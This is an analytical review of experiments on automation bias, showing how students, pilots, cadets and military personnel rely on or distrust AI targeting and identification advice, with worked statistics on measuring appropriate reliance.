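The table still overstates how much B relies on the machine, because she may have reached many of the same answers without it. Suppose she answers each case before she sees the recommendation. Her first answer matches 140 of the 160 right recommendations and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, and she keeps it in all 148 cases. Those cases cannot be used to measure her reliance, because she would have given the same answers without the machine.

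That leaves 52 cases. In 20 of them she was wrong and the machine was right, and she switched to its answer in 10. In the other 32 she was right and the machine was wrong, and she switched in 2. So she followed 94 percent of all the right advice, but only half of the advice that would have corrected her. She also followed 25 percent of the wrong advice, or ten cases, but in eight of those she would have made the same wrong choice without the machine. The other two were 6 percent of the cases where she had first been right and the machine was wrong.

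For this reason *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts over- and under-reliance only where the person's first answer differs from the machine's, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the two answers match. A tester should still count the eight shared mistakes as harm, because each would be a wrongful attack. The machine's agreement may also have made B confident enough to skip checks that would have exposed some of these mistakes, and this method would not detect that.

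The method requires people to answer once before they see the machine's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with more than one step, usually including a first decision without the advice. Operators of real systems often see the machine's answer first, so asking for their own answer beforehand changes the task and may make them think harder than they would on duty. A tester can avoid this by giving the same cases to a similar group without the machine and comparing the results, but she will learn only about the average operator.

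### How much testing a claim needs

Operator C followed none of the 40 wrong recommendations, but she may have been lucky. Even with a 7 percent chance of following each one, she would follow none of them about one time in 18.

If an operator follows wrong recommendations at a rate p, and her responses are independent, the chance that she follows none of n wrong recommendations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 percent, this chance falls just below 5 percent at 299 recommendations. So if she receives about 300 wrong recommendations and follows none, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that her rate is below 1 percent. If she follows one, the tester needs a total of about 473 to make the same claim.

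The machine must be wrong in all 300 trials. If it errs once in 50 outputs, an operator would have to review about 15,000 ordinary outputs to see 300 errors. At 200 outputs a day, that would take 75 days, and a software update during that time could change the errors the operator has to catch.

Testers can divide the trials among operators, but this weakens their conclusions about each one. If 30 operators each reject all 10 wrong recommendations they see, the group's average rate of accepting wrong recommendations is probably below 1 percent. But 10 trials without a mistake are too few to rule out a rate of 25 percent for any one operator. Three hundred trials with the same decoy would likewise show little about how operators handle other errors. The same limits would apply if passing such a test were a condition for fielding a weapon.

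### Planted errors, test awareness and low stakes

Testers can save time by planting errors. If they put 300 in a run of 1,500 outputs, the test is ten times shorter, but the machine appears to be wrong at least 20 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. Operators who notice will probably trust it less and check it more, as the fall in TOAST scores among users of the 60 percent program suggests. The test would then underestimate how often operators would follow wrong advice from the real machine, which fails so rarely that they may stop checking it. Testers can avoid this by giving 300 operators 50 outputs each, with one planted error, but they would then learn almost nothing about any individual. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because testers can plant only errors they have thought of.

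People who know they are being tested may behave differently, whatever the system's error rate. An operator who suspects a trick may examine each label more carefully than she would late in a night shift. Another may check less because she assumes that nobody would give her a badly flawed system. Secretly planting errors during real operations would remove this problem, but it could get someone killed.

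Most experiments also have very little at stake. Porter and Fealing paid participants one dollar, plus a possible bonus of up to another dollar, and 174 of the 294 earned no bonus. They suggest that losing a single point may not have been enough to make trust drop quickly. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were lay people or online workers, and about seven experiments used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. The review also cites evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer matters more to them, so low-stakes experiments may exaggerate over-reliance. But combat also brings fear, fatigue and haste, which could make people more likely to accept whatever the machine recommends. An experiment without these pressures cannot show which effect is stronger.

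Tests with real weapons are more realistic but yield few trials. In one of Mezzacappa and colleagues' live exercises, 18 soldiers used armed drones to drop training rounds, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Even if each soldier had received one wrong recommendation and rejected it, the true rate of following wrong advice could have been 15 percent.

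## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automated systems

The best-known experiments on automation bias used simulated cockpits, not weapons. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint.

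Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six, for example by reporting a gauge in the red when it was not. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events | Average number right, with the aid | Average number right, without it |
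|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two in three of its wrong instructions, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or the map.

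Yet in the NASA figures, the students with the aid gave five more right responses over all 100 events than those without it. They gave about 11 more where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without the aid performed better, but in these figures that is true only of those 12 events. The aid is therefore worth keeping unless a mistake made when it fails is more than 1.8 times as bad as one made when it works. With a weapon, it is easy to argue that such a mistake is that much worse, because a wrong instruction may send a missile at the wrong vehicle.

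These students over-relied on the aid even though they under-trusted it. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94 percent. The students who most often followed wrong instructions also tended to say that the aid had let them offload responsibility (a correlation of 0.66), but they said so afterwards, and some may have been explaining away their mistakes.

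Skitka gave a similar task to 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs, and found no significant difference between the two arrangements in either kind of error. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. In the pairs, the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and only the first could press the buttons. The result is therefore a reason for caution about relying on a colleague who has other work, but weak evidence about one whose sole job is to check.

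Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of airliners with computerised displays in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Some pilots later remembered seeing cues that they had expected but that were not there. An operator's sincere statement that she checked a target is therefore weak evidence that she did.

### Why people check a reliable machine less

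When an operator has several tasks, each check on the machine takes her attention from something else, and if the machine is nearly always right, she nearly always finds nothing wrong. So she checks less often, which improves her other work and does no harm until the machine fails while she is looking elsewhere.

If a better machine earns more reliance, its users may miss more of the errors that remain, a problem researchers call the reliability paradox. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review of 40 studies of automation bias describes how people who rely on decision support become less vigilant in seeking and using other information.

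Suppose a machine produces 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong, and the operator catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. Engineers then halve the error rate, but the operator now checks so seldom that she catches only 15 of the 50 errors, and 35 get through. If she had still caught 80 percent of them, only 10 would have got through. The number of missed errors rises only if the share she misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. A buyer who knows only that the new version has half the error rate cannot tell whether more or fewer errors will get through.

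Skitka's experiment could not test this directly because every aided student had an equally reliable aid. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied reliability in a simulation closer to war, in which 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. The software was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Some versions only organised the information, while others recommended decisions. Correct advice saved time. At 80 percent reliability, the software's errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised information. At 60 percent, errors in both kinds of support reduced accuracy. Cummings (2004) also found automation bias when software recommended a single way to redirect missiles in flight to new targets.

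A plausible explanation for the 2007 result is that a recommendation gives the operator less reason to look at the raw data, because she no longer needs them to reach a conclusion. When the system only organises the information, she must still reach her own conclusion and may notice something that does not fit. A sample of 18 people is too small to show whether this explanation is right.

If an automated aid is unreliable enough, people perform worse with it than without it. According to *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017), earlier reviews put this threshold at about 70 percent reliability, but they averaged over widely varying studies, and the figure needs testing before anyone applies it to finding targets. Skitka's results show how far the threshold can move. If her students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would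 have stopped helping once its reliability fell to about 80 percent. In practice they would probably have checked a less reliable aid more often, which would have moved the threshold again.

### Workload and the effort of checking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort matters more for the design of a targeting cell, because a commander can change the number of steps in a check more easily than her analysts' attitudes to AI.

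Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias occurs even when people have a single task, although many researchers had believed it arose only when people had several at once. In single tasks, it typically occurred when people had to diagnose a problem and checking the machine's answer was complicated. An analyst with nothing else to do may therefore still accept a wrong target nomination if verifying it means comparing a dozen intercepted calls with two days of video.

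Time pressure can make this worse even without bias. If software nominates 30 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, one analyst can check only 12 of them. Even a sceptical analyst must accept, reject or postpone the other 18 without checking them. The number of unchecked nominations rises if the software gets faster, even at the same error rate, or if a commander moves two of three analysts to other work. Such a unit needs more analysts or fewer nominations, because training on automation bias would not give analysts enough time to check every target.

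The automated aid in Skitka's experiment did not free attention for other work. Students who had it tracked the moving target no better than those without it, and found the session just as difficult. Managers who cut staff because they expect automation to reduce the workload may find that it does not.

### When people see the machine fail

People who notice an automated system's mistakes can come to trust it too little. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, reported three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an imperfect detector. The students considered the detector trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters explained why it might err.

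One mistake usually justifies only a small loss of trust. Suppose an operator thinks a system is equally likely to be right 95 percent of the time or 80 percent of the time, so she expects it to be right 87.5 percent of the time. She then sees one error. An error is four times as likely from the worse system, so the chance that she has the worse one rises from 50 to 80 percent, and she should now expect 83 percent accuracy. Ten correct outputs in a row would raise that to about 89 percent, slightly above where she began. Switching the system off after the first error would be an overreaction unless she can do better than 83 percent by herself.

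Some mistakes justify a sharp drop in trust because they reveal a cause. If the operator sees the system label a snow-covered bus as a missile launcher, she should trust it much less in snow, but her trust in it under other conditions need not change. By this standard, the students were wrong to treat errors as evidence about the detector in general.

People can adjust their trust only to the errors they see, which may not be representative of all the errors a system makes. An operator easily notices when a system labels her own vehicle as hostile, but she may never learn that it mistook a farmer for a fighter three kilometres away. She may then trust the system more where it performs worse.

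Telling people how reliable a system is can partly replace that experience. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested a type of aid designed to help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. It identifies friends by their transponders and shows "unknown" for everyone else, including a friend whose transponder has broken.

The chance that "unknown" means an enemy depends on how many friends have working transponders, but the soldier sees the same signal regardless. In a group of 50 friends and 50 enemies, if 90 percent of the friends have working transponders, "unknown" appears for five friends and 50 enemies, so it means an enemy 91 percent of the time. If only 60 percent do, it appears for 20 friends and 50 enemies, and means an enemy 71 percent of the time.

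Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with and without an identification aid, whose reliability varied. The experimenters told half of them how reliable it was, and those participants adjusted their general readiness to call a target hostile more appropriately than the others did. Trust in the aid's feedback was correlated with reliance on it, but beliefs about its reliability were not. This is odd if people base their decisions on how reliable they think the aid is, though a study of 24 participants could easily miss a modest correlation. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) sums up the Canadian military project on such aids similarly, writing that users' trust guides how they use the system but is not necessarily well calibrated.

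### Simulated drone strikes

Skitka's students could have caught every mistake by looking at their instruments, but the participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had no comparable way to catch mistakes. Before the task, they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The experimenters explained that a missile fired at the wrong place would kill innocent people, and so would enemies left alive.

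In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a picture meant enemies and a tilde meant civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident she was. After a robot gave its opinion, she could change her answer. She then rated her confidence again and decided whether to fire.

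In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 people in the United States did the task online with one of three virtual robots. The robot told participants that it was fallible and that the decisions were theirs. It did not process the pictures used in the task, and it disagreed with participants in half of the trials, whether they were right or wrong. Participants never learned the correct answers.

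| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identifications changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire that went against the first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

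Accuracy fell only in the trials where the robot disagreed, by 18 percentage points among the students and 24 among the online participants. In those trials, the online participants ended up less accurate than chance. Because the robot disagreed in half of the 12 trials, the overall loss was about 9 points for the students and 12 for the online participants.

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students followed the physical robot no more than the projected one. Online, people changed their identifications in 65 percent of cases when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and in 68 or 69 percent when the robot talked and responded to them. Giving military software a plain interface would reduce this effect very little.

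Less confident students were more likely to change their identification to match the robot's. Those who changed had started with an average confidence of 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. The scale does not measure probability, but confidence after the change was 48, so these students had adopted the robot's answer without becoming surer of it. They then had to decide whether to kill. Participants were less willing to change an identification of civilians than one of enemies, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that real operators might resist wrong advice to do harm more than wrong advice to refrain.

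It is less clear that participants reasoned badly. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. When there are only two possible answers and two independent judges disagree, the more accurate judge is more likely to be right, so anyone who believed those ratings should have switched to the robot's answer. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better at the task when they had almost no evidence for it.

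Holbrook and colleagues note that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, but 12 trials gave them little chance to do so. A robot that was right 80 percent of the time would disagree with someone who was right 72 percent of the time in about 37 percent of trials, and by chance it would disagree in six or more of 12 trials about one time in four. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people place a good deal of trust in an unfamiliar machine before they have seen whether it is reliable, but weak evidence that they would keep trusting it after seeing it fail, and the camouflage studies suggest they might not.

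Participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, so haste does not explain the result either. More time could not bring the symbol back. An operator with a blurred image and no second source likewise gains nothing from an order to think carefully before she approves.

### From students to trained crews

Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats and was not particularly stressful. Their participants had to remember a symbol, whereas a trained crew knows what a missile launcher looks like and which roads it uses, and can often consult another sensor or ask for another opinion. Crew members have also practised with their system, may have seen it fail, and work under rules on when they may fire.

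There is some evidence that expertise and a familiar task reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none gave experts a task that fitted their work. The studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. The comparison covers few studies, which also differed in other ways, but it is a good reason not to apply the figure of two in three to a targeting cell. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests the effect of expertise more directly by comparing cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public.

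Responsibility might also make crews more careful than students. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps careful people feel more accountable, in which case adding accountability to an operator's job description would change little.

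Other differences suggest that there would be more over-reliance in the field. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, and its users knew that it would, but a crew may go for months without seeing a failure. A junior operator who holds fire against the system's advice may have to justify the decision to her commander, while the students faced no consequences for ignoring the aid. The students could also check the aid against simulated gauges that were always right. An enemy who can deceive the software may be able to deceive the instruments that operators would use to check it.

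## Experiments and surveys with soldiers and officers

Military training might make people better at judging a machine's advice or more willing to obey it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. Researchers later repeated the experiment with cadets.

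Participants practised identifying five aircraft and learned each time whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they next received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. Participants were told either that this adviser had been extensively tested and trained for the task or that it was still in testing. They could then change their answer.

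They changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice agrees with a first answer about half the time, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them, somewhat less often than the participants in Holbrook's simulated drone strikes.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in the effect of people's background in AI, which they scored from 0 to 1 by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They predicted that people with no background would be wary of AI, beginners would rely on it too much, and experts would be more balanced. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent for people with no background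 to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the highest score.

This curve is flatter than those figures suggest, and switching did not peak among beginners. The average background score was 0.23, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. In the simple averages, switching peaked near the average score. The adjusted model adds 1.289 times the score to the log-odds of switching and subtracts 1.547 times its square. It therefore peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, which is higher than most participants scored. The 16 percent is a prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest score in the sample, the same coefficients give about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background.

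Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a change is also not necessarily automation bias. The share of changes that were corrections is more informative about appropriate reliance. Among people who had done badly during practice, only about half of the changes were corrections when AI background was low, against nearly 70 percent when it was high. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to defer to the AI, even if it hardly changes how often they do. The higher figure is uncertain because few people had much AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

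Participants with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested. Those with more trust switched substantially more often when it had been. An armed force that publishes test results to win over sceptical operators may therefore mainly reassure those who already trust the system.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Its analysis of errors uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

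| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice identifications that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds coded as "algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |
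| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often both groups followed wrong advice when they received it, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The adjusted figures leave those rounds out and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and views of AI. Their margins of error do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

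Even the adjusted figures may understate the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. If half of the advice was wrong and people's first answers were as accurate as in practice, the cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of their 258 rounds with wrong advice, and they gave it up in 20, or 10 percent. The civilians would have started with the right answer in about 414 of 796 and given it up in 143, or 35 percent. The real figures may be closer together, because practice had no time limit and used clear pictures.

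The same calculation raises doubts about why the cadets did better. They may have resisted wrong advice because they were good at recognising aircraft, without understanding AI any better. The civilians were hardly better than chance in practice, so they had little reason to stick to their answers when the advice differed. Adjusting for practice scores should remove this effect, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

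Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They did not test cadets before and after training, or compare them with similar people who had applied to West Point and gone elsewhere. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets attend an American military academy and answered in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. They argue that the dates matter little because recognising aircraft takes no technical knowledge. That is a fair point about the task, but three years of using AI tools could easily change how readily people believe an AI's advice.

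One result counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Once the analysis separated cadets from civilians, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. However, the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it would have missed a curve like the one in the earlier paper.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Chance determined whether either kind of adviser was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing that had no bearing on accuracy. The paper treats their response as a sign of good calibration, and giving more weight to a better-tested source is sensible, but the cadets would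 presumably respond the same way to a manufacturer's exaggerated claim.

### An inflated count of aversion

The paper also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than automation bias. It concludes that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But the 45 percent cannot be a count of people who rejected correct advice.

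The two groups together had 2,108 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis of wrong advice used 870 of them, so at most 1,238 had correct advice. The paper codes 947 rounds as aversion, which is at least 76 percent of those with correct advice, or about 90 percent if the advice was right half the time. In a task with two possible answers, a person can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. Participants would therefore have had to be wrong at first in at least three quarters of the rounds with correct advice, whereas blind guessing would have made them wrong in only about half.

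The most likely explanation is that the paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. On that definition, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. In such cases, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI.

If this is what happened, the 45 percent does not measure aversion, and the two groups could differ greatly despite their similar figures. A proper measure would count how often participants kept a wrong initial answer when the AI was right. Even then, as the paper says of its own measure, they might have kept it because they were confident in themselves rather than because they distrusted the AI. The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem, because it counts people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. But it covers only one form of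 automation bias, and the experiment could not show whether cadets overlook things when a system gives no warning.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests that military personnel are wary of AI. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

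Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The experiments produced no evidence of automation bias, although he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. On its project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team had left open whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability.

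The gap in approvals shows that the source of the information affected decisions. Approval rates alone do not show whether it made them better or worse, because that depends on how often each source was right. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 nominations from analysts and 70 of 100 from software. If 75 of the analysts' nominations and 85 of the software's are real targets, the officers favour the less reliable source. If the figures are 85 for the analysts and 75 for the software, their preference is sensible. If only 40 of the software's nominations are real, the officers rely on the software far too much, even though they approve more of the analysts' nominations.

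A comparison with human analysts can also miss automation bias. An officer might approve 19 of 20 nominations from analysts and 17 of 20 from software without looking at the evidence for any of them. She would still be averse to the algorithm by the measure in this experiment.

The larger gap for strikes with high collateral damage might likewise be a reasonable response to risk. Suppose an officer believes that analysts are right 92 percent of the time and the software 85 percent. If she needs to be 80 percent sure before a strike that endangers few civilians, she approves nominations from both. If she needs to be 90 percent sure when many civilians are nearby, she approves only those from the analysts. She trusts the software equally in both cases, and she under-trusts it only if it is more reliable than she thinks.

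The effect of added information is the most useful result for designers, but it too has more than one possible cause. An officer who can examine the evidence has less need to judge a nomination by its source, and according to the abstract, explanatory features led to more thoughtful evaluations. But the gap would also close if the extra detail made weak nominations look convincing. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment on explanation styles, explanations with examples made people less likely to resist wrong advice. Researchers could distinguish between these causes by mixing false nominations with true ones and checking whether the added information helps officers reject the false ones.

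The experiments cannot show whether officers in Gaza approved nominations within seconds, as press reports claim, because a unit can order quick approvals from people who would be more sceptical if the choice were theirs. Scepticism about each nomination also does not necessarily reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in scale with a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and a system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the human process's targets and 40 percent of the system's, they would authorise 80 and 7,300 strikes a year respectively.

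### AI labels in a gunner's sights

An Australian experiment avoided the problem of having no right answer. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner using a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team 500 metres away. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

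Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past a member of the team. The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). Some clips had right or wrong labels like those of commercial recognition software. The correct decision was to shoot a stranger who produced a weapon and to hold fire otherwise. The labels made no difference to the decisions of the first 54 trainees, who saw clear footage. The researchers then darkened and blurred the footage for another 27, in case the first group had seen too well to need help.

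| Labels on the clip | Right decisions, clear footage | Right decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group. But each percentage comes from only about 216 decisions for the clear footage and 108 for the blurred footage. By a rough calculation, either experiment could have missed an advantage of about 10 percentage points for correct labels over incorrect ones.

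In the experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the system's labels were wrong as often as they were right, so they gave trainees no information for choosing between two answers. The trainees knew from their briefing that labels could be wrong, and many said that they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. Ignoring the labels was therefore appropriate reliance. This points to a simpler explanation than the one Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in the paper, which is that people may under-rely on AI, perhaps because they prefer what they can see for themselves. To find under-reliance, researchers would need to show that people also ignore labels that are usually right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use a system that is right 80 percent of the time.

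The trainees' mistakes are more worrying than their neglect of the labels. They seem to have shot too readily, although the report concludes that they hesitated to fire. It bases this conclusion on clear footage, where 96 percent of decisions were right when it came to holding fire and only 69 percent when it came to shooting. These figures seem to be the shares of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot that were correct. If so, since half of the clips showed a weapon, the trainees must have shot the stranger in more than four in ten of the clips without one and failed to shoot in only about 2 percent of the clips with one.

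The report's statistical model supports this reading. For clear footage with wrong labels, it estimates a 94 percent chance of a right decision when a stranger in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32 percent when the stranger carried a camera instead, so about two in three trainees would have shot someone holding a camera. The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape. A reliable label that said "camera" could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the trainees had no reason to trust the labels.

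In the blurred footage, trainees said that incorrect labels had affected their decision negatively in 45 percent of cases and that correct labels had affected it positively in 38 percent, but neither kind of label had a measurable effect on what they decided. They also remained highly confident in their decisions when they were wrong. An operator may therefore sincerely believe that a system helped her, or that she decided correctly in spite of it, when her record does not support that belief.

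### What officers say they trust

Researchers have asked senior officers directly about trust. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko's article for West Point's Modern War Institute also describes a survey at the war colleges about AI-enhanced technologies on the battlefield. The services will choose their future generals and admirals from among these officers.

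Both surveys used a conjoint design, in which researchers describe imaginary systems with randomly chosen combinations of features. They can estimate how much a feature matters by comparing the average rating of systems that have it with the average rating of systems that lack it. In the battlefield survey, nearly 100 officers each read nine scenarios about a war with a powerful rival and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. The scenarios varied nine features, covering how the system was used, what resulted and who oversaw it. The survey produced more than 800 ratings, but they came from a small group of officers who were not a representative sample of the American military.

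Officers trusted the battlefield systems more when they were precise, had human supervision and did not use lethal force. Trust fell sharply for systems that carried out strikes autonomously. Officers also had more trust in systems that reduced civilian casualties, protected friendly forces, contributed most to the mission and were used in compliance with international law. In the strategic survey, precision, human control, non-lethal use and international oversight also increased trust. Lushenko cites a survey of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues that found largely the same concerns.

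Officers gave higher ratings to more precise systems, which is encouraging because appropriate trust should follow capability. But the ratings reflect more than capability, because a single rating of "trust" does not separate how well an officer thinks a system works from how much risk she is willing to accept. Even if she expects a system to recognise vehicles equally well in intelligence work and in strikes, she may reasonably demand more certainty before a strike.

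Officers may also misjudge what a precision figure means. One respondent wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The survey described highly precise systems as having few false positives, but where real targets are rare, a system with a low false positive rate can still be wrong in about half of the cases it labels "hostile". An officer who looked only at that rate could trust the labels far too much.

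In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets, however, followed bad advice less often than civilians of their age. The two findings are compatible, because one compares cadets with senior officers and the other compares them with civilians. But a survey of attitudes is a poor substitute for observing what people do, since the survey result alone might suggest that young officers would readily follow bad advice.

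Earlier research found distrust of drones among soldiers who direct aircraft from the ground. Lushenko says that Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 that these soldiers' preferences depended on risk. The soldiers trusted aircraft with a pilot on board more than drones when troops on the ground were under fire. The findings were controversial, especially among drone operators.

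This distrust concerned uncrewed aircraft, not software that chooses its own targets, so it is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. The soldiers were right to prefer crewed aircraft if those protected troops better in a firefight. If drones did equally well, the preference was under-trust and could have led to deaths by delaying help. Researchers would have to compare how the two kinds of aircraft performed in similar fights to tell which was the case.

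### Why stated trust and advice-taking diverge

In the West Point experiment, cadets had slightly higher average trust in AI than the comparable civilians, but they followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. Within each group, people's trust scores did not predict whether they would follow the wrong advice.

The average trust score combines different opinions. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting, and also more likely to consider it dangerous. Among civilians, the share who agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans exceeded the share who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets slightly more disagreed than agreed. This statement comes closest to measuring how well respondents think AI performs, and the cadets' answers to it fit their behaviour. Someone can find AI exciting and useful without believing that it identifies hostile aircraft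 more accurately than she does.

Reliance also depends on how well people do the task themselves. Suppose two operators both expect some software to identify aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time. Without it, the first is right 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. If there are only two possible answers and the software's errors are independent of the operator's, the software is right in about 31 percent of its disagreements with the first operator and about 73 percent of its disagreements with the second. The first operator should therefore usually keep her answer and the second should usually switch, although they trust the software equally.

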